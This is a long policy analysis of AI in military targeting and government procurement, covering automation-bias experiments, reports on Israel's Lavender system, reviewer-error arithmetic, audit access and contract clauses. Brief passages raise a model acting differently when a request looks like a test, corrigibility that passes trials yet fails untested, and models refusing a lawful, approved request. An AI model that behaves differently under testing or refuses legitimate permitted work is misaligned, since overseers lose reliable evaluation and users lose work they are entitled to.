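Automation bias is undue trust in machine advice, and algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency to reject good advice because it came from a machine. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) looked for both in a military task. They recruited about 9,000 adults, roughly 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, several of its allies, China and Russia.

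Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. They practised five times without a time limit and learned after each attempt whether they were right. In ten harder rounds, they had 10 or 7 seconds and could see only some of the aircraft's distinguishing features, or none. In most rounds they then received a recommendation from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. The instructions described the algorithm or analyst as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing. Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied whether the recommendation was correct.

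Participants changed their answer 23% of the time after receiving advice. That figure includes rounds in which the advice agreed with their first answer, so they presumably gave way more often when it did not. Their response to AI advice depended on how much they knew about AI:

| Background in AI | Estimated chance of switching after AI advice |
|---|---|
| Lowest | 20% |
| Level at which switching peaked | 25% |
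| Highest | 16% |

Skill at the task mattered too. Participants who had identified every practice aircraft correctly switched their answers after AI advice 18% of the time, compared with more than 25% for those who had identified none. When the adviser was described as fully tested, participants followed the human analyst more often than the AI, but when it was "still undergoing testing", they followed the AI more often. That is a concern for a military that wants new models in use within 30 days of their release.

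These numbers measure how readily people defer, which is only partly bias, since someone who switches from a wrong answer to a right one has used the aid well. Horowitz and Kahn measured people's background in AI rather than assigning it, so other differences between the groups could explain part of the curve. The harder rounds raised switching by about 3.5 percentage points, but they combined less time with a worse picture, so they can't isolate the effect of haste. The participants were also members of the public, with no lives at stake.

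An operator working through a queue of nominations may be in a worse position than these participants, who committed to an answer before they saw the advice. The operator sees the machine's answer first, so she has no earlier answer of her own to defend. The advice in the experiment was also only an identification, whereas a current language model can add a fluent argument for its conclusion. The experiment tested neither difference, but both could plausibly make people defer more.

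Civilian governments have relied on human review for years, with discouraging results. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 policy documents that all called for some human role when an algorithm informs a decision. Of these, 23 were proposed or enacted laws, including the European Commission's draft AI Act, and ten others concerned risk scores used in American criminal justice and in one county's child welfare office. Green concluded that the vast majority of research suggests people can't reliably do the checking that such policies assign to them.

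Green's second, political objection is that requiring human review makes a doubtful algorithm look safe, so an agency can adopt it without fixing its flaws. When the algorithm fails, the agency and the vendor can blame the official who clicked "approve". Much of this evidence comes from courts and welfare offices, so it may not fully apply to soldiers who train together on one system. But an officer in a targeting cell often can't postpone a decision until he has read the file, as a judge usually can.

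### The Patriot crews and the Gaza reports

In 2003, two friendly-fire accidents involving American Patriot missile batteries killed three people. One involved a Royal Air Force Tornado. The Patriot is an air-defence system whose software tracks objects in the sky and helps the crew tell friendly aircraft from enemy aircraft and missiles. Horowitz and Kahn describe a cascade of human and machine failures that began with an error in an automated decision aid. The system for identifying friendly aircraft also failed, and the organisation's established practice of defaulting to the automated settings made matters worse.

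An approval step is a weak defence when a crew has learned to leave the machine in its automatic setting and the identification system also fails. The crew will tend to treat the machine's classification as settled, and the failure removes the evidence that could have contradicted it.

The best-known recent case is Israel's use of Lavender, a system that helped produce target lists in Gaza. In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham described how the military used it in +972 Magazine and Local Call, citing six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional discussion forum, reviews his account and the dispute over it. Operators reportedly approved Lavender's recommendations after about 20 seconds and treated them as equivalent to a human analyst's work. The contested figures include an error rate of 10% and a list of 37,000 targets.

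The Israel Defense Forces acknowledged that Lavender exists but described it as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. They said their systems are "designed to aid human analysis, not to replace it" and called the reported figures "baseless in fact".

Taken at face value, the figures leave very little time for review. One officer spending 20 seconds on each of 37,000 names would finish in about 206 hours, or roughly five working weeks. An error rate of 10% would put 3,700 wrong names on the list. But the 20 seconds could also be the final sign-off after other analysts had spent hours on a target. To judge the review, an outsider would need to know how much independent checking each name had received before the officer saw it.

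The Cove argues that the case is troubling on either account. If the reporting is right, the procedure could not keep up with the pace of the strikes. If the military is right, the procedure was adequate, but it left no documentation that could withstand an independent review.

### What a rushed reviewer lets through

A simple calculation, with invented numbers, shows how much depends on the reviewer:

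Wrong approvals = nominations × error rate × (1 − share of errors caught)

Suppose a system nominates 100 targets an hour and 10 of them are wrong. A reviewer who catches half of the errors approves 5 wrong targets. A rushed reviewer who catches only one in ten approves 9, even though she can reject any target and is formally responsible for every strike.

A more accurate machine does not necessarily improve the outcome, because its owner may use it to work faster:

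| Illustrative case | Nominations per hour | Error rate | Share caught | Wrong approvals per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful reviewer | 100 | 10% | 50% | 5 |
| Rushed reviewer | 100 | 10% | 10% | 9 |
| Machine half as error-prone, used twice as fast, rushed reviewer | 200 | 5% | 10% | 9 |
| Reviewer who sees only the machine's own faulty data | 100 | 10% | 0% | 10 |

The formula leaves out legitimate targets that a suspicious reviewer rejects, although rejecting them can also lead to deaths. It also treats errors as evenly spread, although one outdated database could produce dozens at once.

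There is real pressure to use the extra speed. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) describes a demonstration by the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps with the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's AI-assisted targeting software. A team of 20 did targeting work that had taken 2,000 people in 2003. But if Clark is right about conventional staffs, some of the 1,980 people no longer needed used to catch mistakes.

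Sources disagree about how much human review remained in the Iran campaign. Admiral Brad Cooper, the American commander in the Middle East, said in March 2026 that humans "will always make final decisions on what to shoot". Global Security Review's *Why the “First AI War” is Still a Human Struggle* (2026) describes human judgment as central to the campaign's targeting and calls it a misunderstanding that AI has removed people from the loop. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), an advocacy report, argues that under realistic conditions supervision turns into "rubber-stamping". The experiments suggest this can happen but not that it always does, since most participants kept their own answer most of the time. Cooper's statement doesn't settle the dispute, because the rushed reviewer in the example also makes the final decision.

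### From approving to monitoring

American doctrine may be moving towards a looser form of review. In June 2026 Bloomberg reported that the Pentagon had approved a new version of its joint targeting doctrine in April without publishing it. The main change, which Amoussou (2026) relays in *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire*, is that the new text would have AI start some steps of the process under a person's supervision. Under the existing procedure, a human operator initiates each action. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI tools do not select and strike targets on their own and that military leaders still decide on the use of force.

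*Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?* (Wondrasek, 2026) quotes the doctrine as describing "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The doctrine also reportedly warns against over-reliance on AI output. Both accounts are second-hand, but there is official evidence that the doctrine was revised. The U.S. Air Force's *Doctrine Quarterly* (2026) announces a new Air Force targeting publication, released on 1 May, that adopts changes from the joint doctrine, including 50 revised definitions. Its summary of the changes mentions new requirements on civilian harm but does not mention AI.

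Approving and monitoring differ mainly in what happens when the person does nothing. If the system needs approval and the operator is overwhelmed, nominations pile up and nobody acts on them, but if she only monitors, the system goes ahead with whatever she has not examined. In the worked example, every wrong nomination she had no time to open would go through. The seriousness of this depends on which steps the AI may start without asking. Mistakenly sending a drone to take another photograph does little harm, but when the system assigns a weapon to a target, the monitor has much less time to intervene.

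Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) warns that the standard of civilian protection could gradually fall as armed forces come to accept limited human judgment. It calls on each state to explain in its own doctrine how it will maintain that standard when it uses AI. The public cannot check whether an unpublished doctrine contains such an explanation.

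### People err too, and some weapons can't wait

People also kill the wrong people without AI. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes commanding an American Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in August 2009. Twenty hours into a firefight, radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in. His snipers reported seeing movement through their scopes, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised them to fire, and they wounded two fellow Rangers.

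Ramos had several sources that all pointed the same way, but they may not have been independent, since men who have heard that the enemy is near are more likely to see the enemy in a moving figure. He thinks an AI system that combined the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome. But he opposes letting machines make the decision in close ground combat, where they would have to infer what a person in a window intends. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, on the open ocean or in structured airspace.

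His case shows that human review should be judged by whether a person and a machine together make fewer serious mistakes than either would alone, not by whether the reviewer is perfect. A reviewer who catches a tenth of the errors barely passes this test, and a good analyst might do better by ignoring a poor machine.

In missile defence, a person may have no time to contribute at the last moment. Sari (2026) notes in *Target Selection by AWS* that militaries have so far used autonomous systems mainly against targets such as missiles and military aircraft, in places where civilians are mostly absent. Some officials expect the range of targets to grow. Craig Martell, then the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said he no longer thought it possible to have a human in the loop for every autonomous decision (Washington Times, 2024). Ross Coffman, a retired Army general, told the military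 news site Task & Purpose (Schogol) that America's adversaries are developing weapons that fire automatically when they detect movement.

When a system has to react in seconds, people must rely mostly on limits set beforehand and on choosing when to switch it to automatic. The Patriot deaths show that these controls don't solve the problem. Few civilians fly in a war zone, but many friendly aircraft do, and a crew that leaves the system on automatic has made its most important decision before any of them appear.

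### Requirements that would buy control

Buyers could write most of the missing conditions into their specifications and operating procedures. The following terms would suit planned strikes better than missile defence:

| Condition | Possible requirement | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | A minimum review time and a limit on nominations per reviewer | Compare logged review times with the limit |
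| Independent information | At least one source that the nominating system did not use, with the date of every record | Plant outdated records in an exercise and count how many get through |
| Competence | Training on the system's known failures | Test reviewers on cases with known answers |
| Authority to refuse | A refusal needs no more paperwork than an approval | Compare refusal rates between units and interview reviewers |
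| A system that stops | An abort command that works within a stated time | Time it in trials, including with a jammed radio link |

A minimum review time is expensive to implement because it requires more reviewers. If each nomination needs three minutes, one reviewer can handle 20 an hour, so a system that produces 100 an hour needs five reviewers. A buyer who adopts the rule without hiring them will get a backlog, followed by pressure to waive the rule. Reviewers can also let the time pass without looking at anything, so the rule has to be paired with some measure of what they catch.

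Displaying the machine's uncertainty helps only if its confidence scores match how often it is right. The Cove describes a hypothetical Australian commander with 90 seconds to authorise a strike that a coalition partner's AI has recommended with a confidence of 0.94. Unless testers have established that about 94 of every 100 such recommendations are correct in similar conditions, she can't treat the score as a 94% chance that this one is correct. It also matters when the score is shown. Wondrasek describes a proposal by Eli Talbert to hide it until the analyst has recorded an initial judgment, and to require a one-sentence reason. Analysts would then regain the advantage that participants in Horowitz and Kahn's experiment had of forming a view before seeing the machine's output.

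An override rate, the share of recommendations that reviewers reject, does not show how many errors they miss. In the worked example, the rushed reviewer catches one of the ten errors in 100 nominations and lets nine wrong targets through, so her override rate is 1%. A perfect reviewer would have the same rate if the machine made only one error in 100 nominations. To tell the two cases apart, a buyer has to know how many errors there were to catch, which means planting known errors in exercises or examining a sample of approved targets afterwards.

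The Cove suggests procedures that would help with both. A second officer would have to agree to any AI-recommended strike above a set level of risk. A legal adviser would ask five fixed questions, including whether the target is lawful on evidence "independent of the AI". After a strike, the unit would record which model made the recommendation, how confident it was and how people verified it. The Senate committee's draft would provide some of the information needed, since it calls for monitoring data and records of the logic behind target selection. Liang's summary of the draft mentions no minimum review time and no measurement of what reviewers catch.

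Green would require an agency to justify in writing any algorithm it wants to adopt for high-stakes decisions, and to produce evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public would then review the case, and the agency could not use the algorithm without approval. A military could not publish everything such a review would need, but it could show the evidence to the defence committees in Congress. The test would have to cover the people as well as the software, because a vendor can deliver the timer, the display and the logs, but only the armed forces can supply enough trained reviewers, and commanders who will accept a reviewer's refusal.

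## Testing, records and audit access

A buyer needs access to the system and its records to measure how many errors its reviewers miss. Vendors can let a buyer test the model, read its usage logs, see how they trained it, or examine its weights. A buyer often gets one of these four kinds of access without the others.

### Four kinds of access

In the earlier example, an intelligence agency retrained its report-ranking model to favour one region. An auditor thinks the ranking looks odd but doesn't know about the retraining.

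Permission to run tests is usually the easiest to get. The auditor can write pairs of reports that differ only in the region they mention, submit both and compare the rankings. If reports about one region consistently rank higher, she has found the bias without seeing inside the model. But she can find only biases that her test reports trigger. If the retraining affected only reports that mention a certain port, she would miss the change unless her test reports happened to mention that port.

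A system can also pass thousands of tests and still fail often in use. If a model fails on a share p of requests, the chance that it passes n independent tests is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. After 3,000 tests without a failure, the auditor can therefore be 95% confident only that the model fails less than once in 1,000 requests. A system that handles 100,000 requests a day could still fail almost 100 times a day. This estimate assumes that the test requests resemble real ones and that the model doesn't behave differently when a request looks like a test.

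Logs of real use record who asked, what the model answered, which version was running and what the user did next. They could show the auditor the day the ranking shifted and who installed a new version that morning. They are also the best evidence of misuse, because no test of a model can reveal what people did with it. The record of target selection in the Senate committee's draft law would be such a log. But logs contain only what somebody decided to record, and they don't show how the model would handle new situations. If the model wrote an explanation for each ranking, the log would contain that too, but the explanation is also model output and may not describe how the model arrived at the ranking.

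Training records include the data, the instructions to the people who rated the model's answers, and the history of later changes. Here the auditor would quickly find the retraining in them. They can also reveal a fault that no tester would guess, such as a set of examples that a single office labelled. But she can't determine from them exactly what the model learned, since even developers keep finding abilities and faults they did not plan.

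The auditor can learn less from examining the weights than from reading the source code of ordinary software. In an ordinary program, she could search for the line that raises a region's score. A neural network has no such line, because each answer comes from billions of multiplications and additions, and a single weight contributes to many unrelated answers and means little by itself. She could compare the weights with an older copy to prove that someone had changed the model, but she could not learn from the comparison what the change does.

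The weights are still valuable because they let the auditor experiment. She can run as many tests as she likes without the vendor watching, switch off the runtime safeguards, and retrain a copy to check for abilities it doesn't normally show. She can also record the numbers that pass through the network as it runs.

### What current methods can establish

Interpretability researchers study those internal numbers. They look for a pattern that appears whenever a model deals with a concept, such as a region, and then suppress or amplify it to see whether the answer changes. If suppressing the pattern evens out the ranking, the auditor has good evidence that it contributed to the bias. She can't rule out other causes, because these methods explain only part of what a large model computes. This makes the methods better for finding a fault than for certifying that a model has none.

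Another problem for evaluators is that developers may have trained a model on the test questions. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports that NIST is trying to avoid this with a platform that grades models on exclusive data. A good score on unseen questions is more informative, but the platform covers only selected areas.

Some parts of controllability are fairly easy to test. An engineer can time a shutdown command, check that a retrained model behaves as intended on a set of examples, and compare the log with what happened. Corrigibility is harder to test because it is a disposition. A model that accepted correction in 3,000 trials might still resist in a situation that nobody tested, and inspecting its weights or training records would not rule that out.

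### What the civilian rules ask for

Civilian agencies work under two memoranda of 3 April 2025 from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office that Vought directs. The first, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21, 2025), sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI. AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects people's rights or safety, whether or not a person oversees that decision.

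An agency must test such a system before using it, write an impact assessment, monitor the system afterwards and train its operators. People harmed by a decision must be able to get a human review, where appropriate. A named person must sign to accept the risk. An agency without access to the code, model or data must either query the service and observe the outputs, or send test data to the vendor, which runs the test and returns the results. M-25-21 therefore guarantees only the first kind of access.

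An independent reviewer within the agency who did not work on the system's development must review the impact assessment. Small pilot projects are exempt from the minimum practices. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice that would increase risks overall or create an "unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days, and the agency must publish a summary as far as law and policy allow.

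The second memorandum, OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), or M-25-22, governs contracts and is stricter about testing. When an agency runs its own evaluation, it must use data that the vendor can't see and that resembles the data in real use, and the vendor must provide enough access and time for the testing. An agency may let the vendor do the testing instead, but must demand results detailed enough for someone else to verify or reproduce, if practicable.

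Other required terms protect the agency as a customer. Contracts must permanently bar vendors from training commercial models on non-public government data without the agency's consent. They must also reduce lock-in, for example by making data and models portable, so that changing vendors doesn't cost too much. OMB encourages, but does not require, another term that would matter for control, under which the vendor returns to the previous version if a new one fails performance standards.

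M-25-22 applies to contracts from solicitations issued since 30 September 2025, but it excludes common commercial products with embedded AI, such as a word processor that suggests text. AI features in software an agency already licenses can therefore fall outside these terms.

Vought's December 2025 memorandum on "unbiased" models, M-26-04, calls mainly for documents. An agency may also request the method behind the vendor's bias tests, or a description of any training done abroad. Vought acknowledged that an agency buying through a reseller depends on the original developer's willingness to supply this information. Hickok (2026) criticises the memorandum for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts. M-26-04 lets agencies ask about training, which the test requirements in the other two memoranda don't cover, but agencies have little means of checking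 the vendor's description.

None of the three memoranda sets a pass mark for tests. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (2025), a law journal article, uses the term "intermediate instruments" for the tools that turn high-level principles into procedures. An agreed test with a pass mark would be one such instrument. Without it, two agencies could test the same model, reach opposite conclusions and both comply with the memoranda.

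### Tests for national security systems

M-25-21 and M-25-22 do not cover national security systems, and M-26-04 is optional for them. NSPM-11 is meant to fill this gap. In it, Trump gave Hegseth and the director of national intelligence 120 days, until 3 October 2026, to submit standard methods for testing, evaluation, verification and validation. Hegseth is to act through the director of the National Security Agency (NSA). The methods should cover both new systems and those already in service. Trump also asked for plans for an AI test range, if Congress provides the money, and for a governance policy that follows M-25-21 "to the extent appropriate".

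The White House reviews the test methods first, and the agencies then publish them "where appropriate". No public version appears to exist as of early December 2026. The agencies may have missed the deadline, or they may have finished the methods and kept them classified, as the White House text allows. In October, the NSA joined NIST and other bodies in advising organisations on handling incidents involving "super intelligence", but that is a different task from testing a product before purchase.

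| Rule | What it gives the buyer | National security systems | Status, early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-25-21 | Tests, if necessary through the vendor, and monitoring | Excluded | No replacement appears to be public; NSPM-11 cites it as a model |
| M-25-22 | Tests on data hidden from the vendor, and terms on data and lock-in | Excluded | No replacement appears to be public |
| M-26-04 | Vendor documents, with some information on training | Encouraged | In force until 11 December 2027 unless OMB extends it |
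| NSPM-11 test methods | Standard tests of unknown content | Covered | Due 3 October 2026; none public |

Nguyen and Horowitz write that a standard is "only as good as the means to verify it", and they want Congress to write the memorandum's major elements into law. Keeping the Pentagon's test methods secret makes it harder for an adversary to find what the tests miss. But secrecy also weakens the first premise of using purchasing to improve AI, which is that vendors can tell what would satisfy the buyer. A start-up without cleared staff may have to guess at methods that a large company's cleared staff may get to read.

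The NSA has a key role in a new voluntary government programme that tests companies' models. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* that the NSA's deputy director wants access to "all" models but did not say which companies take part. A civilian agency choosing between two models can't tell from public information whether the NSA has examined either.

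### What agencies have reported

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document that they follow the minimum practices for high-impact AI, and they must stop using systems that don't comply. The main public evidence is the inventory of AI uses that each agency publishes every year. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies have the strongest demands for control, but they are exempt from the inventory and so publish the least about the AI they have.

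Fifty-six federal agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI for 2025, more than twice the previous year's total, according to ExecutiveGov's *Federal AI Use Cases Surge Past 3,600 as Agencies Scale Adoption*. They classed 445 of these uses, about one in eight, as high-impact. The Department of Veterans Affairs accounted for 215 of the high-impact uses, including a tool that summarises clinical data (GovExec, 2026).

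The minimum practices apply only to high-impact AI, so it matters how an agency classifies each use. OMB presumes that certain uses are high-impact, but an agency can decide in writing that a particular one isn't. Agencies did so for 110 uses, according to AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory* (2026). Some of those decisions may well be right, since software can assist with a sensitive task without determining the outcome. But FedScoop found that the number of high-impact uses disclosed varies substantially between agencies, which suggests that they don't all apply the definition the same way.

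Evidence on whether agencies follow the practices is patchier. The Department of Labor told FedScoop that it had paused or discontinued every use that did not meet the standards. Its published inventory listed a single high-impact use. If the department's account is accurate, the rule can make an agency stop some uses of AI. Several Justice Department bodies had not completed the required assessments when FEDagent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement* appeared, though they said the work was in progress. Patrick Eddington of the Cato Institute, a think tank, complained in the article that the department's inventory made it extremely difficult to tell who was auditing or stress-testing the systems.

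The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, has found gaps in agencies' AI inventories. The Small Business Administration published none from 2021 to 2024, according to MeriTalk's *SBA Falls Short on Mandated AI Disclosure, GAO Warns*. Its first inventory, published in March 2026, listed seven uses, all in early development. The Internal Revenue Service had 126 active AI uses in June 2025, but GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 65 of them were either too sensitive to publish or research projects exempt from publication, which left fewer than half for the public list.

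GAO also found that agencies do not systematically collect lessons from their AI purchases, despite White House guidance (Lyskawa, 2026, *GAO Says Agencies Should Reflect On AI Procurements*). An agency that discovers a vendor's tests were worthless may therefore not tell the next buyer. M-25-22 provides for a shared online repository of contract language and other tools that only the executive branch can read. The repository could help if agencies contribute to it.

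### Fewer testers at the Pentagon

The Pentagon's rules require more testing than the civilian memoranda do. For major weapons, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation checks the results. Congress created the office in 1983, after troops in Vietnam received inadequately tested M16 rifles that failed in combat. Its staff don't work for the programmes they examine, and the director reports to both the defense secretary and Congress.

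On 27 May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader. He wrote that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" (Military Times, *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader*, 2025). He expected the cuts to save more than $300 million a year, about 80% of the office's budget, which CBS News reported was about $377 million.

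The authorised civilian posts listed in a table in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) total 89 in May 2025, 30 a month later and 45 in January 2026. Between May 2025 and January 2026, the land warfare team fell from 19 posts to 5, while the cyber security assessment team went from 10 to 9. A letter to Hegseth from two Democrats, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, gives a higher starting figure of 126 (Office of Senator Warren (2026)). Depending on the baseline, the first cut removed about two thirds or three quarters of the civilian posts.

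The office also reduced the number of programmes it oversaw, from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 a year later. On GAO's figures, it had about three programmes per civilian post before the cuts, nearly six just after them, and about four in January 2026 if the list had not changed again. These ratios understate the loss because Hegseth's order also ended the office's contractor support. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit research organisation, had provided analysts and managed the test data, and the office's staff lost access to the data for about two months.

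Staff told GAO that they had to cover more programmes, or kinds of warfare they did not know well, and that this raised the risk of weapons reaching troops with undocumented shortfalls. Staff have an interest in saying so, and GAO did not identify a defective weapon that got through because of the cuts. GAO also found that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes. But GAO itself concluded that the office had lost capacity for oversight, and warned that effective oversight will be difficult if the shortages continue.

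Oversight of testing is particularly weak for fast-track purchases. In February 2026, the testing office oversaw only 15 of roughly 110 efforts under the middle tier of acquisition, a Pentagon route for rapid prototyping and fielding. Its staff worried that the military departments could choose this route to avoid operational testing. Given Hegseth's 30-day target for new models, military AI could easily end up on fast tracks with little independent oversight of testing.

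Congress has opposed the cuts to the office. The defence act for fiscal 2026 requires the secretary to request enough money for the office to do its legal duties. Warren and Norcross say the Pentagon isn't meeting this requirement and, as of May 2026, had not justified the cuts.

### Who sees the results

A government can inspect a system thoroughly and keep the findings to itself. What each party can see depends on the contract, on secrecy rules and on where the model runs. The usual position is roughly this:

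| Party | Usually sees | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Buying agency | Its own tests and logs, and the vendor's summary documents | The vendor's trade secrets |
| Vendor | Training records, weights and its own tests | Classified logs |
| Inspector general | The agency's records | Gaps in what the agency kept or obtained |
| Congress | Reports that the law requires, GAO audits and classified briefings | Dependence on what agencies disclose |
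| Public | Inventories, usage policies and published test reports | Classification, trade secrecy and other limits on release |

Inspectors general, the watchdogs inside federal departments, have a legal right to their department's records and can subpoena documents from contractors, so they come closest to being able to see both the government's and the contractors' records. But the defense secretary can stop an audit by the Pentagon's inspector general that involves intelligence or sensitive operational plans if he decides national security requires it. The inspector general must then report this to Congress.

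Trade secrecy and classification can together prevent anyone from seeing all the evidence needed to explain a fault. Suppose the vendor's original training made the report-ranking model slightly favour one region, and the agency's retraining made that bias much worse. The agency can read its logs and its own retraining data but not the original training data, which the vendor treats as a trade secret, and the vendor can't read the classified logs. Each could inspect its own part carefully and reasonably blame the other. Finding the cause requires someone with access to both parts, and the contract is the best place to specify who that is.

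The civilian rules don't solve this. Under M-25-22, a contract must not stop an agency from "internally disclosing" how the vendor tests its product or what the tests found. That protects an official who wants to warn a colleague, but a vendor can still ask for a clause that keeps the results from the public. Vought has a good reason to advise against demanding weights, since a leaked copy could destroy the vendor's business. The buyer could protect the weights and still have them examined, for instance by sending a cleared auditor to the vendor's premises, but M-26-04 has no such provision.

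The government can withhold audit findings from the public even when they are unclassified. In July 2026 the Pentagon designated GAO's entire annual report on the F-35 fighter "controlled unclassified information", a label for material that is restricted but not secret, so GAO could not publish it. This had not happened in two decades of F-35 reports, according to POGO's *The Bunker* (2026).

On 30 July the operational test office removed the links to 25 years of its annual reports. The Pentagon called this "a proactive measure designed to strengthen U.S. operational security posture". Babel's *Pentagon closes access to weapons test reports*, citing Bloomberg, attributes the removal to concern that other countries could use AI to find American weaknesses in the reports. The concern is reasonable, because AI makes it easy to combine thousands of harmless-looking details. But the law requires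 the office to give Congress a version that "is unclassified and does not require safeguarding or dissemination controls", and POGO argues that a second statute requires the Pentagon to make that version public.

Removing the links also did little to keep the old reports from foreign governments, which could have downloaded them at any time in 25 years. The files themselves were still on the Pentagon's website on 17 August, and POGO has since republished them. The security argument is stronger for future reports, but those are also the ones from which outsiders could have learned how the Pentagon's new autonomous weapons perform in trials.

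## Contract terms that remove the vendor's control

A government that has thoroughly tested an AI system and kept every log can still lose it if the vendor switches it off. Since January 2026, American policy has aimed to ensure that only the government can restrict, alter or stop a system it depends on. A contract can grant permission to use a model in one sentence, but removing the vendor's technical ability to interfere is harder and usually means changing where the model runs and who can update it.

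### Five ways a vendor keeps a hand on its model

Suppose a military engineer has to clear a blocked harbour and asks a language model how much explosive would bring down a damaged bridge pier. The request is lawful and her commander has approved it, but the vendor's usage policy may forbid help with explosives. The model may also refuse because its developer trained it to turn down such questions from the public, or a classifier on the vendor's servers may block the question before it reaches the model.

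A government user who gets a good answer in March may get a more cautious model after an update in April. A vendor that hosts the model can also end the service altogether.

A filter tuned for millions of ordinary users will sometimes block a soldier's legitimate request, even when the vendor does not object to her work.

### The any-lawful-use clause

Hegseth's strategy of 9 January 2026 requires the Department of War to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He allowed 180 days for putting any-lawful-use language into contracts, a period that ended on 8 July. His order covers all the department's contracts for AI services, whether for office work or for targeting.

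Under such a clause, the engineer could ask her question without breaching the contract, but she might still not get an answer. A government lawyer could argue that a vendor who licenses a model for all lawful uses and then blocks one has failed to deliver what it agreed to. The vendor's lawyer could reply that the government licensed the product with its existing filters. Hegseth's memorandum doesn't settle the point.

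He also tried to make vendors easier to replace. Programme managers must insist on modular designs, with interfaces documented well enough for another company to connect its components without the main contractor's help. If the Pentagon could exchange one model for another in a few days, no single vendor's restrictions would matter much. But the strategy also makes quick access to the newest models a "primary procurement criterion", which makes the Pentagon depend on frequent updates from a few companies, and each new model may refuse different things from the last.

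### The civilian clause, from March to October

The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates government-wide contracts, went much further in a draft clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (March 2026). The clause would have given the government an irrevocable licence to use an AI system for any lawful purpose for the length of the contract. Under its terms, the system "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of the vendor's "discretionary policies". The clause would also have overridden any conflicting terms, including those of a developer whose model another company was reselling.

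Under the next sentence of the draft, this ban on refusals did not require the vendor to retrain the model or alter its weights. In the engineer's case, the vendor would have had to lift its classifier but could have left a trained-in refusal alone. This would have given vendors an incentive to train the restrictions they wanted to keep into the model, even though a refusal in the weights is much harder to adjust than a filter.

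The draft would also have made misuse harder for the vendor to notice. It called for "eyes off" handling, which meant company staff could view government data only when strictly necessary to provide the service or respond to an incident, and would have to log each access. The vendor would have had to make a reasonable effort to let the government try a major new version for 30 days before retiring the old one. It would also have had to give notice within seven days of identifying a change that materially weakened safety guardrails. GSA evidently wanted to keep the guardrails but did not want the vendor's own policies to determine what the government could ask.

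Other parts of the draft would have made systems easier to inspect and correct. Vendors would have had to provide a means of human oversight and intervention, summarise the steps between a request and its answer, and let agencies run their own automated tests at any time. The two sides could renegotiate the licence for a particular order, so a vendor with enough bargaining power might have won back some of its restrictions.

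After industry objected, GSA withdrew the broad licence in a second draft on 17 June. According to the law firm Venable's summary, *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026), the new licence covered only the work defined in the contract or order and the model's "commercially available features", unless the parties specified otherwise. That seems to leave a vendor's ordinary filters in place, since they are part of the commercial product. GSA also conceded that the government would have to give written notice and a chance to fix the problem before terminating a contract for cause, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026).

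GSA issued the final clause as a "class deviation", a departure from its own purchasing regulation that works as policy until GSA withdraws it or completes a formal rulemaking. The clause took effect on 19 October 2026. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that contracting officers may also add it to existing contracts. In describing the changes, she does not mention a return to the March licence. The government may now suspend use of a model "at any time", whereas the June draft allowed suspension only until the vendor had fixed a performance problem. The final clause keeps the seven-day notice of weakened guardrails.

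### How the purchasing route changes the bargain

Even when the Pentagon orders its staff to insert a clause, a vendor can refuse to sign. The vendor's standard terms usually apply in a commercial purchase, so the government has to bargain for broader rights. Tillipman notes in Washington Technology that the company often wants something in return, and that contractors restrict the government's use of their products all the time.

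An agency that receives AI as an add-on to existing software has even less room to negotiate, because changing the AI terms means renegotiating the whole software agreement. The final GSA clause may help, since it expressly covers document and productivity tools that contain a language model.

On a government-wide schedule, the master agreement can bind agencies to a usage policy that GSA accepted, but any clause GSA adds to the agreement also applies to every agency that orders under it. According to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, GSA planned to add its new clause to the schedule on 6 November, and the clause generally takes precedence over a vendor's conflicting policies and terms of service.

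No such default applied to the Pentagon's 2025 agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, because other transactions leave the limits to bargaining.

### NSPM-11: from permission to capability

Trump's memorandum of 5 June, which also covers usage rights, directs agencies in section 2(c) to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no commercial entity or adversary is able to "prevent use of, disable or degrade, or materially modify" an AI system on which American personnel depend for their missions. The phrase "without Federal Government knowledge and approval" follows the ban on modification.

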